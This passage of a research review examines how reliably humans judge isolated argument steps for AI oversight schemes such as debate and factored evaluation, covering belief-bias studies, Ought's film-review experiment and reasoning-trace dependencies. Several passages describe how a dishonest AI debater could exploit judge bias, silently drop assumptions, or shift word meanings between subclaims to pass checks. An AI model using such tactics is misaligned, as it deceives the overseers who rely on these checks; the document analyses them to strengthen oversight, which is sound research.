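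If the threshold is most of the problem, asking a different question might avoid it. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) reports two experiments in which people saw two syllogisms side by side and had to pick the valid one. There was no evidence of belief bias. But this format requires someone to know beforehand that exactly one of the arguments is valid. A debate judge normally has to assess a single disputed inference, with no valid one to compare it with.

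### Rules and words without familiar content

Replacing familiar words with letters or invented ones removes the influence of belief, but it also removes meaning that can help people reason. The best-known demonstration is the Wason selection task, which tests reasoning about a conditional rule. Participants see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but they pick 3 much more often than 7. Nothing behind the 3 could break the rule.

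The same confusion can lead someone to accept a faulty step in a proof. Every multiple of 4 is even, so an odd number cannot be a multiple of 4. But someone who reverses the rule will wrongly conclude that every even number is a multiple of 4.

Lampinen and colleagues made people choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Their estimates imply that participants who took more than 80 seconds were right about 38 per cent of the time on realistic rules (for example, that skydivers must have a parachute) and 16 per cent on arbitrary ones. Faster participants were right about 12 per cent of the time on realistic rules and 8 per cent on arbitrary ones. Scores can fall below chance because people pick the cards that the rule mentions instead of guessing. The error rates overstate how often people would misjudge a finished inference, since choosing which evidence to look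 for is harder than checking a conclusion, but the results show how much familiar content can help.

Lampinen's participants showed some sensitivity to the logic and a slight tendency to say "valid" when syllogisms used nonsense words. Trippas and colleagues tested 125 people on abstract syllogisms, whose conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable. People saw one valid and one invalid argument, and were right 64 per cent of the time when asked to pick the valid one and 60 per cent when asked to pick the invalid one. Much of the difficulty therefore remains when belief cannot influence the answer.

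### The judge who knows no category theory

Irving and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could judge a step without understanding its words. They continue their thought experiment about an enormous proof until the two AI systems disagree about a single inference in category theory, the study of whole families of mathematical structures and the translations between them, called functors. Lightly reworded, the inference is:

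1. The free functor that turns sets into groups is a forgetful functor's left adjoint.
2. Forgetful functors are unique.
3. Left adjoints are unique.
4. So the free functor is unique.

Both systems accept lines 1 to 3, but one of them, Alice, calls line 4 a lie. Irving and colleagues argue that a judge who knows basic mathematics but no category theory can still rule against her. Alice can't switch to disputing line 3, because she has already committed to line 4 as the first mistake. They expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and there is some reason for that unease.

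Putting familiar words in the same places helps. A visitor is the birth mother of a pupil at a school. The school has only one pupil, and every pupil has only one birth mother. So only one woman could be the visitor. This argument is valid, and a judge could see that even if the nouns were nonsense, provided the premises stated how many pupils there are and how many birth mothers each one has.

The original wording is less helpful to a judge who does not know the terms. Line 3 means that each functor has at most one left adjoint, just as each pupil has one birth mother, but the judge might take it to mean that only one left adjoint exists. Line 2 would then seem superfluous, because the other lines look like a textbook syllogism: left adjoints are unique, the free functor is a left adjoint, so the free functor is unique. If a dishonest debater left out line 2, the step would have a gap that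 the judge could not detect from the grammar.

Line 2 is also too loosely worded. A forgetful functor keeps the elements of a structure and drops some of what one can do with them. There is one standard way to turn a group into a plain set. But a ring has both addition and multiplication, and dropping one or the other gives two different forgetful functors from rings to monoids, which have a single operation. Line 2 is therefore true in this case but false in general. The judge only has to decide whether line 4 follows, so someone else would have to catch this error. In a debate there may be no one else to catch it, because the judge looks only at what the debaters dispute, and both have accepted line 2.

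The most serious problem is the word "unique". In line 3, mathematicians mean "unique up to isomorphism": any two left adjoints of the same functor correspond perfectly, although they may be built from different materials. One mathematician might build free groups from strings of letters, and another from collections of equivalent strings. If "unique" has this technical meaning in line 4 as well, the step is sound. If line 4 means that there is literally only one such functor, the step is invalid and its conclusion is false. Alice would then be right to object, and the judge would rule against her because the words match. (The risk is greater still if different people judge the lines separately.)

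Experiments with invented words cannot measure this danger, because a word like "vuff" has no second meaning for the judge to miss. They support part of what Irving and colleagues hoped, that people can follow a deduction with a very simple form without knowing what its terms refer to. An honest debater would still have to insist on definitions before accepting any premise that contains a technical term.

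### Whether better judges or better instructions would help

Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies if human judges prove too biased, the first of which is a majority vote. But a majority vote is wrong more often than a single judge when most people make the same error, as they did with the invalid but believable arguments in the 1983 study.

Another option is to find the better judges and give their verdicts more weight. Irving and colleagues cite Stanovich and West, who could partly predict belief bias from cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Cognitive Reflection Test results also suggest that selection would raise accuracy, but even the more reflective group would misjudge about a third of the arguments with believable conclusions. Individuals are also not very consistent. In the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable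 conclusions and logically equivalent forms. Of the 16 students who accepted one, nine accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected that one, eight accepted the other. A short test might therefore be a poor predictor of how someone will judge the next step.

Mathematical training does not guarantee success either. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the arbitrary Wason problems. People with more formal education tend to reason better, but this may be because good reasoners stay in education longer. Irving and colleagues suggest that teaching or practice might improve judges, but they cite no experiment that shows it.

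Clearer instructions are easy to give, but the evidence that they help is mixed. Irving and colleagues point to a finding by Kahan that people score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them towards what is known and away from what they believe. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues told students to use only the information given and to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, and they repeated this at the end. Students accepted 67 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 66 per cent in the experiment before. The two groups of students differed in other ways, so this is not a clean test, but it gives little reason to think that the earlier students had simply misunderstood the task. A bonus of 50 pence for a correct answer also improved performance on the Wason task only marginally.

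These remedies also have to work against debaters who are trying to win. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to exploit the judge's belief bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and do harm otherwise.

Their remaining suggestion is to learn which questions people cannot judge reliably and avoid asking those. The experiments support this more than they support any of the other remedies. People were close to perfect on comparisons with one premise and, in one of the 22 studies that Trippas and colleagues reanalysed, on simple syllogisms too. A debate could therefore continue until the disputed inference is that simple. Factored evaluation would have to split every step that far, which means many more checks and many more chances for mistakes.

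## Steps cut out of their argument: what is lost with the context

Participants in the syllogism experiments had everything they needed on the page, but steps in real arguments usually depend on something written elsewhere. A step has *enough context* if seeing the rest of the argument would not change a careful checker's verdict. Line 5 of the proof about multiples of 3 does not have enough context on its own, because a checker who does not know that n is a whole number may reject the step even though it is sound. The more dangerous mistake is to accept a faulty step because the line that would reveal the fault is not shown.

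### A line that passes alone and fails in place

Suppose someone claims that there is a single positive number d such that adding d or less to any number x that is at least 1 raises the square of x by less than 1. They offer this proof.

1. Let d be a positive number, the same for every x.
2. Let x be any number that is at least 1.
3. Take d = 1/(3x), which is positive because x is.
4. If h is between 0 and d, then (x + h)² − x² = 2xh + h², which is at most 2/3 + 1/9 and therefore less than 1.
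5. Since x could be any number that is at least 1, d works for all of them.

The claim is false. If d is 0.01, adding it to 100 raises the square from 10,000 to 10,002.0001, and a smaller d fails in the same way for a larger x.

The error is in line 3. Line 1 fixed d before x was introduced, so line 3 cannot give d a value that depends on x. But a checker who sees only lines 2 and 3 has no reason to object, since anyone who has a number x may define d as 1/(3x). Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3. Line 5 uses the standard rule that whatever holds for an arbitrary x holds for every x. That rule applies here only if d does not depend on x, and a checker who sees only lines 4 and 5 cannot tell that it does. Five people who each checked one line could therefore approve the whole proof, even though its conclusion is false.

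If the proof introduced x first and then chose d to suit it, the same calculation would correctly prove the weaker claim that every x has its own d. The mistake is therefore the order in which the proof introduces the two numbers, which a checker cannot see from line 3 alone.

Choosing which lines to show the checker is also hard. Line 3 does not use line 1, so someone listing the lines it uses would leave line 1 out. Only a person who had already noticed the conflict would know to include it.

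*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) sorts what a step may need into three groups: statements from the proof itself, results and conventions from outside it, and trivial background rules. A step can use a statement from the proof only while that statement applies. If a proof assumes that n is even to deal with one case, the assumption no longer applies when the case ends, and a checker given only one line may not know which case it belongs to.

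Sun had a language model check 21 research-level proofs by writing out each step in detail. It rejected all ten faulty proofs but failed to verify three of the eleven sound ones, which Sun blames on unstated conventions. One proof, for example, never says that a certain group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent its elements, though specialists would take this for granted. The model had the full text of that proof, so even a complete argument may not give a reader from outside the field enough context.

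### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought's film-review experiment is the closest direct test of how people judge isolated steps. For each of 51 reviews by Roger Ebert, an expert who had read the whole text wrote a main claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false.

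The expert then built a *claim tree* to argue for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the full version, several subclaims support the main claim, and short quotations from the review support each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Ought also made a version without subclaims, in which quotations support the main claim directly (depth one), and a version with only the main claim (depth zero).

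The analysis covers the 49 trees for which at least four people judged every step. The main claim was true in 24 of them and false in 25. The full, depth-two versions of these trees contain 207 steps, about four each, and Ought collected 1,552 judgements, each of a single step. Some participants saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Nobody saw the review or the other steps of the tree.

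Participants could not have guessed the answers from general knowledge. When they saw only the main claim, their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims.

Ought had to choose two numbers to turn the estimates into verdicts. The first is a percentile, which determines whose estimate counts for each step. The 50th percentile is the middle estimate, and the 1st is practically the lowest, so choosing the 1st lets the most sceptical participant decide. The second is a threshold that the selected estimate must exceed for the step to pass. The procedure accepts a main claim only if every step in its tree passes.

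| Estimate used for each step | Threshold | Precision (share of accepted claims that are true) | Recall (share of true claims accepted) | Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the best setting, shown in the first row, the procedure accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

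Ought found this setting after seeing the data, by searching for the highest recall among settings with a precision above 0.80. The high precision is therefore partly a product of the search, and would probably be lower on a new set of reviews. Other reasonable settings do much worse. In the last two rows, four in ten of the accepted claims are false. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have been right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in the last row.

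Breaking the argument into smaller steps did not clearly help either. At depth one, the best setting had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65. Ought could not tell whether the difference from depth two was real. The comparison also slightly favoured depth two, because some participants there had more text to work from.

The experiment does not show how often people judge an isolated step correctly, because it has no answer key for the steps. The experts recorded how likely each claim was to be true, not whether the evidence shown supported it. These can differ, because a true claim can rest on weak quotations and a false one can follow reasonably from misleading quotations. Participants leaned towards acceptance, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the expert thought the claim false.

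Ought lists other weaknesses. The experts were its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that would suit small trees. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment. Many participants judged several steps from the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgements from people who reported that they knew too much. Ought suggests that a future experiment might start with simpler arguments, such as ones about arithmetic.

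### What participants could not see and what they overlooked

To find out why the procedure failed, Ought examined the mistakes it made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It counted nine false claims accepted and twelve true ones rejected. (The scores in the table imply eight false acceptances, so one of the two counts is slightly off.)

Some false claims went undetected because the quotations supporting them meant something different in the full review. One was that the film features "a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate, but a reader with only the quotations could easily picture teenagers.

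Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. The false claim has a probability above 0.6 given only the quotation, but below 0.1 given the full text of the review as well. Participants who accept the claim after reading only the quotation are not being careless, because the quotation supports it and the step leaves out the context that makes the claim unlikely.

The opposing expert was supposed to supply the missing context, but could quote only 200 characters. In some cases 300 would have been enough. In others, the correction depended on remarks scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, so no short extract would have been enough.

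However, Ought blames ambiguous or figurative quotations for only three of the nine false acceptances. In eight, participants failed to notice that nothing supported part of the claim, and in eight, the individual steps were too complex. (Most of the trees had more than one problem.) For example, one claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the reviewer wanted its politics to spread. In fact, the reviewer wanted its artistic treatment of history to spread.

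A careful checker could have rejected that step without the review, since the gap was visible on the page. By the definition above, the step had enough context, but people still accepted it. The opposing expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and an omission cannot be quoted. Ought proposed letting opponents make their own claims but had not tried it.

Ought based these counts on its own reading of a few trees, so they don't show how much each cause matters in general. They suggest that more context would have prevented only some of the false acceptances, and that preventing the rest would have required simpler steps or more attentive checkers.

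The rejections of true claims had other causes. In six of the twelve, the evidence was indirect. A reviewer can show that a film is good by describing it warmly for a whole paragraph without ever saying so, and a few short quotations lose that effect. Ought expects larger trees to help with this. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve, so many of these failures provide little evidence about the people who judged the steps.

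### Rewriting a step so that it stands alone

Someone can also rewrite the step to include the context it needs, instead of showing the checker more of the argument. Line 5 of the proof about multiples of 3 becomes "if n is a whole number and 3 divides n·n, then 3 divides n". The faulty line about d becomes "let d be a fixed positive number and let x be any number that is at least 1; then d = 1/(3x)", which any checker should reject.

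Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, studied how well people can rewrite ordinary sentences to stand alone. They count a rewrite as successful if a reader can interpret it without the surrounding text and it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original was in context. For instance, a rewrite of "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" has to name the Croatian national football team and the World Cup.

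Twenty-eight annotators rewrote Wikipedia sentences to stand alone where needed, spending about four minutes on each sentence. Of the 11,290 sentences in the largest set, 31 per cent could already stand alone, 60 per cent needed changes, and 9 per cent depended so heavily on the surrounding text that the annotators gave up on rewriting them. Rewriting made sentences 23 to 24 per cent longer on average.

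Four of the researchers checked 100 of the rewritten sentences and found the content right in 89. In another check, limited to sentences that needed changes, two of the researchers judged 78.5 per cent of the human versions to be complete and correct. So even on topics that need little background knowledge, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the rewritten sentences had lost or altered something. Proofs are likely to be worse, since Choi and colleagues found articles on mathematical and medical concepts harder to rewrite.

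One of the standard edits in their method is to delete linking words such as "therefore", since they make no sense without the preceding sentence. That is reasonable for a sentence that reports a fact, but in a step of an argument, "therefore" marks the inference that has to be checked. Rewriting "4 divides 8·8, therefore 4 divides 8" as "4 divides 8", for example, leaves a true sentence but removes the faulty inference. A rewritten step needs to keep its premises and conclusion together.

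Rewriting a mathematical statement so that it can be checked on its own may mean adding several definitions. In *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) take lemmas, the small results used to prove larger ones, from research papers and supply the missing definitions. One of their examples is "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even", which nobody can check as it stands. The paper it comes from defines F as reciprocal if F(x) = F(1/x) for every positive x, and defines G(t) as F(eᵗ) and H(t) as G(t) + 1. With these definitions the check is short. G(−t) = F(1/eᵗ) = F(eᵗ) = G(t), so G is even, and H is too because adding 1 does not change that.

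In that example the definitions are longer than the lemma. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured on a large scale how much longer statements become when context is added. They used language models to extract unsolved problems from papers and problem lists, and then to add whatever a reader would need. The additions lengthened the average statement from 290 characters to 1,192, about four times as long. If the steps of a long proof grew as much, factored evaluation would roughly quadruple the total reading, mostly because different people would each have to read the same definitions.

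### How much context to add

Adding too little context to a claim can make it look true when it is false. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only by name, a source about another Ann Jansson could seem to confirm it.

Adding too much context to a step makes it harder to tell what is wrong. If "the album was released in 2018" becomes "the compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area* was released in 2018", and the album is not a compilation, a checker has to reject the sentence even though the date is right. Gunjal and Durrett had a language model rewrite claims from chatbot answers, then created evidence that supported the original claim but did not support one of the added details. Their figures imply that such false rejections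 could affect about 2 per cent of claims when the instructions limited what the model could add, and about 10 per cent when they did not. A proof step rewritten to include three definitions and a case assumption carries the same risk, because someone who rejects it may be objecting to the step itself, any of the definitions or the assumption.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) write in *TriQua* that nobody has fully solved this problem. They propose stating the central claim and attaching each qualification separately. "France has a population of 64.5 million" would carry one label for the year and another for the exclusion of overseas departments, so the checker could say which part is wrong. They designed this for factual claims and tested it with language models as checkers, but a proof step could carry similar labels. A person who saw "d: fixed in line 1 for every x" next to line 3 would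 have a good chance of spotting the error.

Another option is to leave a step's wording alone and attach its premises, the earlier steps it depends on. Mukherjee and colleagues did this with solutions to mathematics problems and compared language models that saw the whole solution so far with models that saw only the premises. In wrong answers to grade-school problems, GPT-4o recognised 48 per cent of the steps that contained an error of their own when it saw the whole solution so far, and 55 per cent when it saw only the premises, which it had picked out itself. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 61 to 75 per cent. But both models also rejected more sound steps. The share of sound steps that GPT-4o accepted fell from 96 to 94 per cent, and Llama's fell from 97 to 89 per cent.

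The two methods differed in more than how much context the model saw. With the full context, the model answered one question about each step. With the premises, it answered two, whether the mathematics was right and whether the step was consistent with its premises. A problem with either was enough to flag the step, so the second question alone could have produced some of the extra flags. The result is therefore not clear evidence that irrelevant context distracts checkers. The experiment also used models from 2024 and no human checkers, so it is weak evidence about what people would do.

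*ProofGap* (2026) automates a more complete version of this idea. Its software takes written solutions to exercises in mathematical analysis and generates a separate task for each gap in the reasoning. Each task states the goal and lists the assumptions available at that point. This list is longer than a list of what the step appears to use, but in the proof about d it would include line 1, even though line 3 never mentions that line.

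### Who checks the rewriting

All of these methods can introduce new mistakes, because the version the checker sees may differ from the step in the argument. Researchers usually check a sample by hand. In the data from Mukherjee's team, a model had named the premises of each step. Two team members checked about a tenth of the data and disagreed with the model on 4 of 71 samples.

Specialists have to check statements from research papers. In *LemmaBench*, a language model first decided whether each lemma was complete, and mathematicians then reviewed many of those it passed. They agreed that between 75.5 and 96.5 per cent were complete, depending on the models and the method of finding definitions. The top figure, for lemmas that Gemini 2.5 Pro had both completed and passed, is doubtful because a cross-check elsewhere in the paper, on what appears to be the same set, found only 200 of 254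 lemmas (79 per cent) to be complete.

Son and colleagues paid four doctoral students in mathematics to review problems they felt familiar with. Of 138 reviews, 115 gave full marks on every question, and only five reported a defect that could mislead or block a reader. The students rated notation, terminology, assumptions, clarity of the goal and loose references, with a specialist reader in mind. None of these ratings covers whether the rewritten problem is still the one the source posed, so a clear problem could still differ subtly from the original.

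*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a collection of theorems from theoretical computer science, shows how such a difference can arise. A language model repeatedly looks for undefined terms in each theorem and adds their definitions from a catalogue of the source paper's other statements. The model is told that papers often state a definition twice, once loosely in the introduction and once precisely, and that it should prefer the precise version. If it used the loose one, the theorem would look just as complete but might mean something else.

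Formal proof checkers do not remove the problem. *FaithSieve* (2026), which covers translating the steps of written proofs into the formal language Lean, points out that a strong automatic prover may prove a stronger or broader statement directly and skip the faulty inference in the original. The formal proof is then correct, but it does not check the step that the author wrote.

To check whether a rewritten step is faithful, someone has to compare it with the original in context. In a long argument, that can mean reading much of what factored evaluation was supposed to spare them from reading. This may still be less work than checking the proof, since a person can look up where d first appears without following the calculation, but they have to know that d is what they should look up. If the AI system that wrote the argument also writes the stand-alone versions, it may leave out an assumption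 deliberately.

### When a word changes its meaning between steps

Even a faithful version of every step is not enough if the steps use the same word in different senses. Suppose an AI system argues that a software update cannot damage a company's stored data.

1. Every change in the update is minor.
2. Minor changes cannot affect stored data.
3. So the update cannot affect stored data.

One person checks line 1 and reads in the supporting material that a change is minor if it is under ten lines. Every change in the update is that short, so line 1 passes. A second person checks line 2 and reads in its supporting material that minor changes are those that only alter the wording of menus. Line 2 passes too. A third person sees that line 3 follows from the other two. All three have judged correctly, but the update may contain an eight-line change that deletes the customer records.

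*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, for an AI system trained through debate. As an objection to its own proposal, the paper warns that a debater might define a term differently in different subclaims and so produce an argument that looks valid but is not. Human judges might never notice this if they see only the final subclaims, where the debate stops.

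This is worse than the double meaning of "unique" in the category theory example, where a judge who knew the subject could have spotted the problem from the disputed lines. Even a perfect judge of single steps would fail here, because each step is sound under its checker's reading. The proof about d has much the same problem, since d is a fixed number in line 1 but depends on x in line 3.

The danger depends on the rules of the debate. In versions with cross-examination, a debater can question the other side and win by exposing an inconsistency. In the update example, the debater would only have to ask what "minor" means in each line. Prover-estimator debate, in which one system puts forward subclaims and another assigns probabilities to them, has no such penalty for inconsistency. Buhl and colleagues built their safety case around this version because they hope it avoids a different weakness.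 They list combining the two as an open problem, under the name "gerrymandering".

Definitions can also drift without any intention to deceive. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which many copies of a language model write different sections of a long proof. A reviewer checks each section against its assigned task and the finished sections it depends on. But sections that are plausible individually can still fail as a proof. A section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, a definition may shift between sections, or the final conclusion may differ from the original goal. So a further set of reviewers, also language models, reads the assembled proof from beginning to end.

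People cannot do the same with an argument that is too long for them to read. They could instead ask for a single list of definitions that applies to the whole argument and accompanies every step. In the update example, the person who checked line 2 would then have to decide whether changes of under ten lines can affect stored data, and would reject that line. The list should work for terms that somebody thinks to define, but it would not have helped much with the film reviews, where the misleading words were ordinary ones such as "kids".

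## Knowing what a step rests on: reasoning text and code

Even with a list of definitions, a checker has to work out which parts of the context a step depends on. In the proof about d, a reader could see every line and still miss the conflict between lines 1 and 3. In machine-written text, "depends on" can mean two different things.

### Two ways to depend on an earlier line

Suppose someone asks a language model how many tiles a floor needs, and a note at the top of the request happens to give the answer, 48. The model writes:

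1. The floor is 6 metres by 2 metres, so its area is 12 square metres.
2. Each tile covers a quarter of a square metre.
3. So the floor needs 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48 tiles.

Line 3 has a *logical dependency* on lines 1 and 2, because nothing would justify it without them. It has a *causal dependency* on the note if the model would have written something else without the note. A line's logical and causal dependencies can be completely different. The model may have copied 48 from the note, and might have written it even if line 1 had given the wrong area.

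A local check needs only the logical dependencies. A reader can confirm from lines 1 and 2 that 48 tiles will cover the floor, wherever the model got the number. The causal dependencies are needed to explain the model, for example to predict whether it will get the next floor right without a note. That requires finding out what produced the 48, which the three lines don't show even though they are correct.

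Researchers can test for both logical and causal dependencies by removing an earlier sentence. For a logical dependency, they ask whether a checker can still verify the step. For a causal dependency, they let the model continue from the remaining text and see whether it writes something different.

### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace caused a later one. The model is given the problem and the trace up to the later sentence, and writes the next sentence. The later sentence causally depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one from that text changes the meaning of what the model writes next. The definition excludes the sentence immediately before the later one, because a model missing its last sentence would just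 write it again. In an ordinary argument, that sentence is often the one that "so" or "therefore" refers to.

The traces came from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which had correctly solved 15 grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' output, so any change in the target had to come from the missing sentence. Another model rated how similar the old and new versions of the target were, and the researchers used only the cases where the two were clearly similar or clearly different.

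They then recruited 80 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave them 50 questions each. Each question showed the trace up to the target and marked four of the earlier sentences. Only one of the four changed the target when removed. As a hint, participants also saw how the replacement sentence began. They typically spent about 44 seconds on a question.

On average, participants chose the right sentence 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best participant got 48 per cent. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a detectable difference.

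Taking the most popular answer helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. These majority choices were right 40 per cent of the time (ten questions) according to the body of the paper, and 42 per cent according to the abstract. The first figure is presumably correct, because 42 per cent of 25 is not a whole number. Guessing would get ten or more of the 25 right about one time in fourteen. Over all 50 questions, the most popular answer was also right 40 per cent of the time, and guessing would do that well only about one time in seventy. The participants' shared impression therefore probably contains a little information about causes.

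Participants were also right more often on DeepSeek's traces (38 per cent) than on Qwen's (21 per cent). Guessing at random would have given a score of about 25 per cent on both. The below-chance score on Qwen's traces suggests that participants followed a sensible rule, such as looking for the sentence with the relevant content, but that the rule did not fit how Qwen produced its text.

### Why this says little about checking validity

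One of the questions shows how such a rule can fail. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the obvious choice is an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the length of each sprint. Without that remark, the model started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". It would have taken a different route through the same easy problem, and nothing suggests that this route was wrong.

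The remark is irrelevant to a checker because nothing in it could make a claim about the length of a sprint true or false. But the participants were not checking validity, since nobody asked them whether a step followed from its premises. Someone who chose the sentence about sprint lengths would have picked the right premise for a local check.

In another question, the target says that if Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times 20. Most participants chose an earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The multiplication needs that fact, but the trace repeats it just before the target, so removing the earlier copy changed nothing. The right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The trace also gives that fact twice, but removing one copy did change what the model wrote next. Removing sentences one at a time can therefore miss a fact that the model uses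 if the trace repeats it.

Many of the targets were not inferences. The paper prints eight of the questions on which participants largely agreed, and in five of them the target is a plan or a question, such as "Wait, is that right?" A question like that cannot be valid or invalid. To handle this, Chen and colleagues' software first separates sentences that make a checkable claim from sentences that only announce what comes next. The causal test applies to both groups, but a local check applies only to the first.

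The 29 per cent is therefore evidence against reading a reasoning trace to learn why a model reached its answer, not an estimate of how often people misjudge a step. That evidence is limited to two models and simple problems. All the participants also answered the same 50 questions, so another set could have given a noticeably different score.

### Disagreement about which steps matter

Readers also disagree about the logical structure of a solution. Lim and colleagues compared six formats for reasoning. They asked participants which step led most directly to the final answer (the key step), which step introduced an important supporting fact, rule or verification, and where the reasoning changed to a different approach. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if agreement is no better than chance.

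| Format | Agreement on the key step | Agreement on the supporting step | Saw a change of approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.34 | 0.48 | 48% |
| Chain of thought | 0.30 | 0.07 | 58% |
| Several chains | 0.37 | 0.19 | 45% |
| Plan, then solution | 0.26 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Subquestions | 0.19 | 0.05 | 56% |
| Template | 0.11 | 0.09 | 64% |

All of these values are low. Splitting the reasoning into labelled parts made changes of approach a little easier to see, but did not help people agree on which steps supported which. People agreed least on the supporting step when the reasoning was split into subquestions, which are meant to show how a problem breaks down.

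Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. A four-step solution can have two or three steps that each introduce an important fact, but participants had to choose one. "None" and "not sure" also counted as separate choices, so an unsure participant would count as disagreeing with a decisive one. Lim and colleagues measured agreement because they found it hard to define a correct answer, so the scores don't show how many people were wrong.

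People located planted errors best in the chain of thought, even without agreeing on which step supported the rest. They could recognize a wrong multiplication without knowing what depended on it. An error like the one in the proof about d would be harder to find, because the reader has to connect two lines.

Experienced users also differ in what they look for first. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, one of the nine users first judged whether the model's plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. If an oversight method needs a list of each step's dependencies, these results are a reason not to rely on a single reader to identify them.

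### A correct reading with an old value

Dependencies are easier to identify in code because the computer follows fixed rules about which value a line uses, but people still have to keep track of those values. Here is a short program that decides whether a shop can accept an order for six lamps, traced once correctly and once by a reader who missed an update.

| Line | Correct trace | Reader who still has 12 in mind |
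|---|---|---|
| 1. stock = 12 | stock is 12 | stock is 12 |
| 2. reserved = 5 | reserved is 5 | reserved is 5 |
| 3. stock = stock − 4 | stock is 8 | skims this line |
| 4. free = stock − reserved | 8 − 5 = 3 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| 5. accept the order if free is at least 6 | refuse | accept |

The reader understands line 4 and subtracts correctly but uses a stale value, one that was right until a later line replaced it. Someone preparing line 4 for an isolated check could make the same mistake by attaching line 1 as its premise, since line 1 does give a figure for the stock. The checker would then approve a wrong answer through no fault of their own.

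Swapping lines 3 and 4 would introduce a defect. The computer would calculate free as 7 before reducing the stock to 8. The value of free would stay at 7, so the program would accept an order that the shop can't fill. A reader who expects free to update by itself, as it would in a spreadsheet, would miss the defect.

Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, measured how many such values people can hold in mind. They recruited people online who could read simple Python programs. In one experiment, 15 of them saw ten variables, each paired with a one-digit value, for two seconds per pair, and then had to recall the values. They got about seven right on average, with no clear difference between variables with names like "cherries" and those with single letters.

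In a second experiment, 14 people worked through programs of 11 lines, seeing one line at a time with no way to look back. Each line added or subtracted earlier values. A program ended at the first wrong answer, which came on average around the eighth line. Of the 101 mistakes, 53 could be explained by someone using the value of a different variable, and the other 48 counted as calculation errors. (A figure caption puts the difference at 70 per cent, but 53 is only about 10 per cent more than 48.)

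Calculation errors tended to come early and mix-ups late, as one would expect if memory fills up. But part of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the mistakes. They counted a wrong answer as a mix-up if swapping in another variable would have produced it. With seven small numbers involved, a wrong sum has a fair chance of matching one of those swaps by accident.

The experiment does not directly test stale values either, because no variable changed after it was set. Crichton and colleagues note that updating a value may cause different memory problems from adding a new one. Updates are probably harder to track, because the reader has to forget the old value as well as remember the new one, but these results cannot confirm that.

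In a third experiment, 12 people could look at any line of a short program, but only the line under the mouse pointer was in focus. In 55 per cent of trials people started with the last line and looked up the values it needed, and in the rest they started from the top. Those who worked backwards returned to each line 1.37 more times on average, which the researchers interpret as forgetting, though some of those visits may have been deliberate double-checks. Still, a debate judge who starts from a disputed line and traces back what it depends on would be working in this more demanding way. The difference between the two strategies disappeared when the researchers split the programs into separate functions.

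For code, a computer can remove much of this burden by running the program and printing every variable's current value next to the line being checked. The checker of line 4 then sees "stock = 8, reserved = 5". No equivalent tool exists for written arguments, so nothing shows the checker of a proof in ordinary English what each symbol stands for at line 40.

### Defects that no single place reveals

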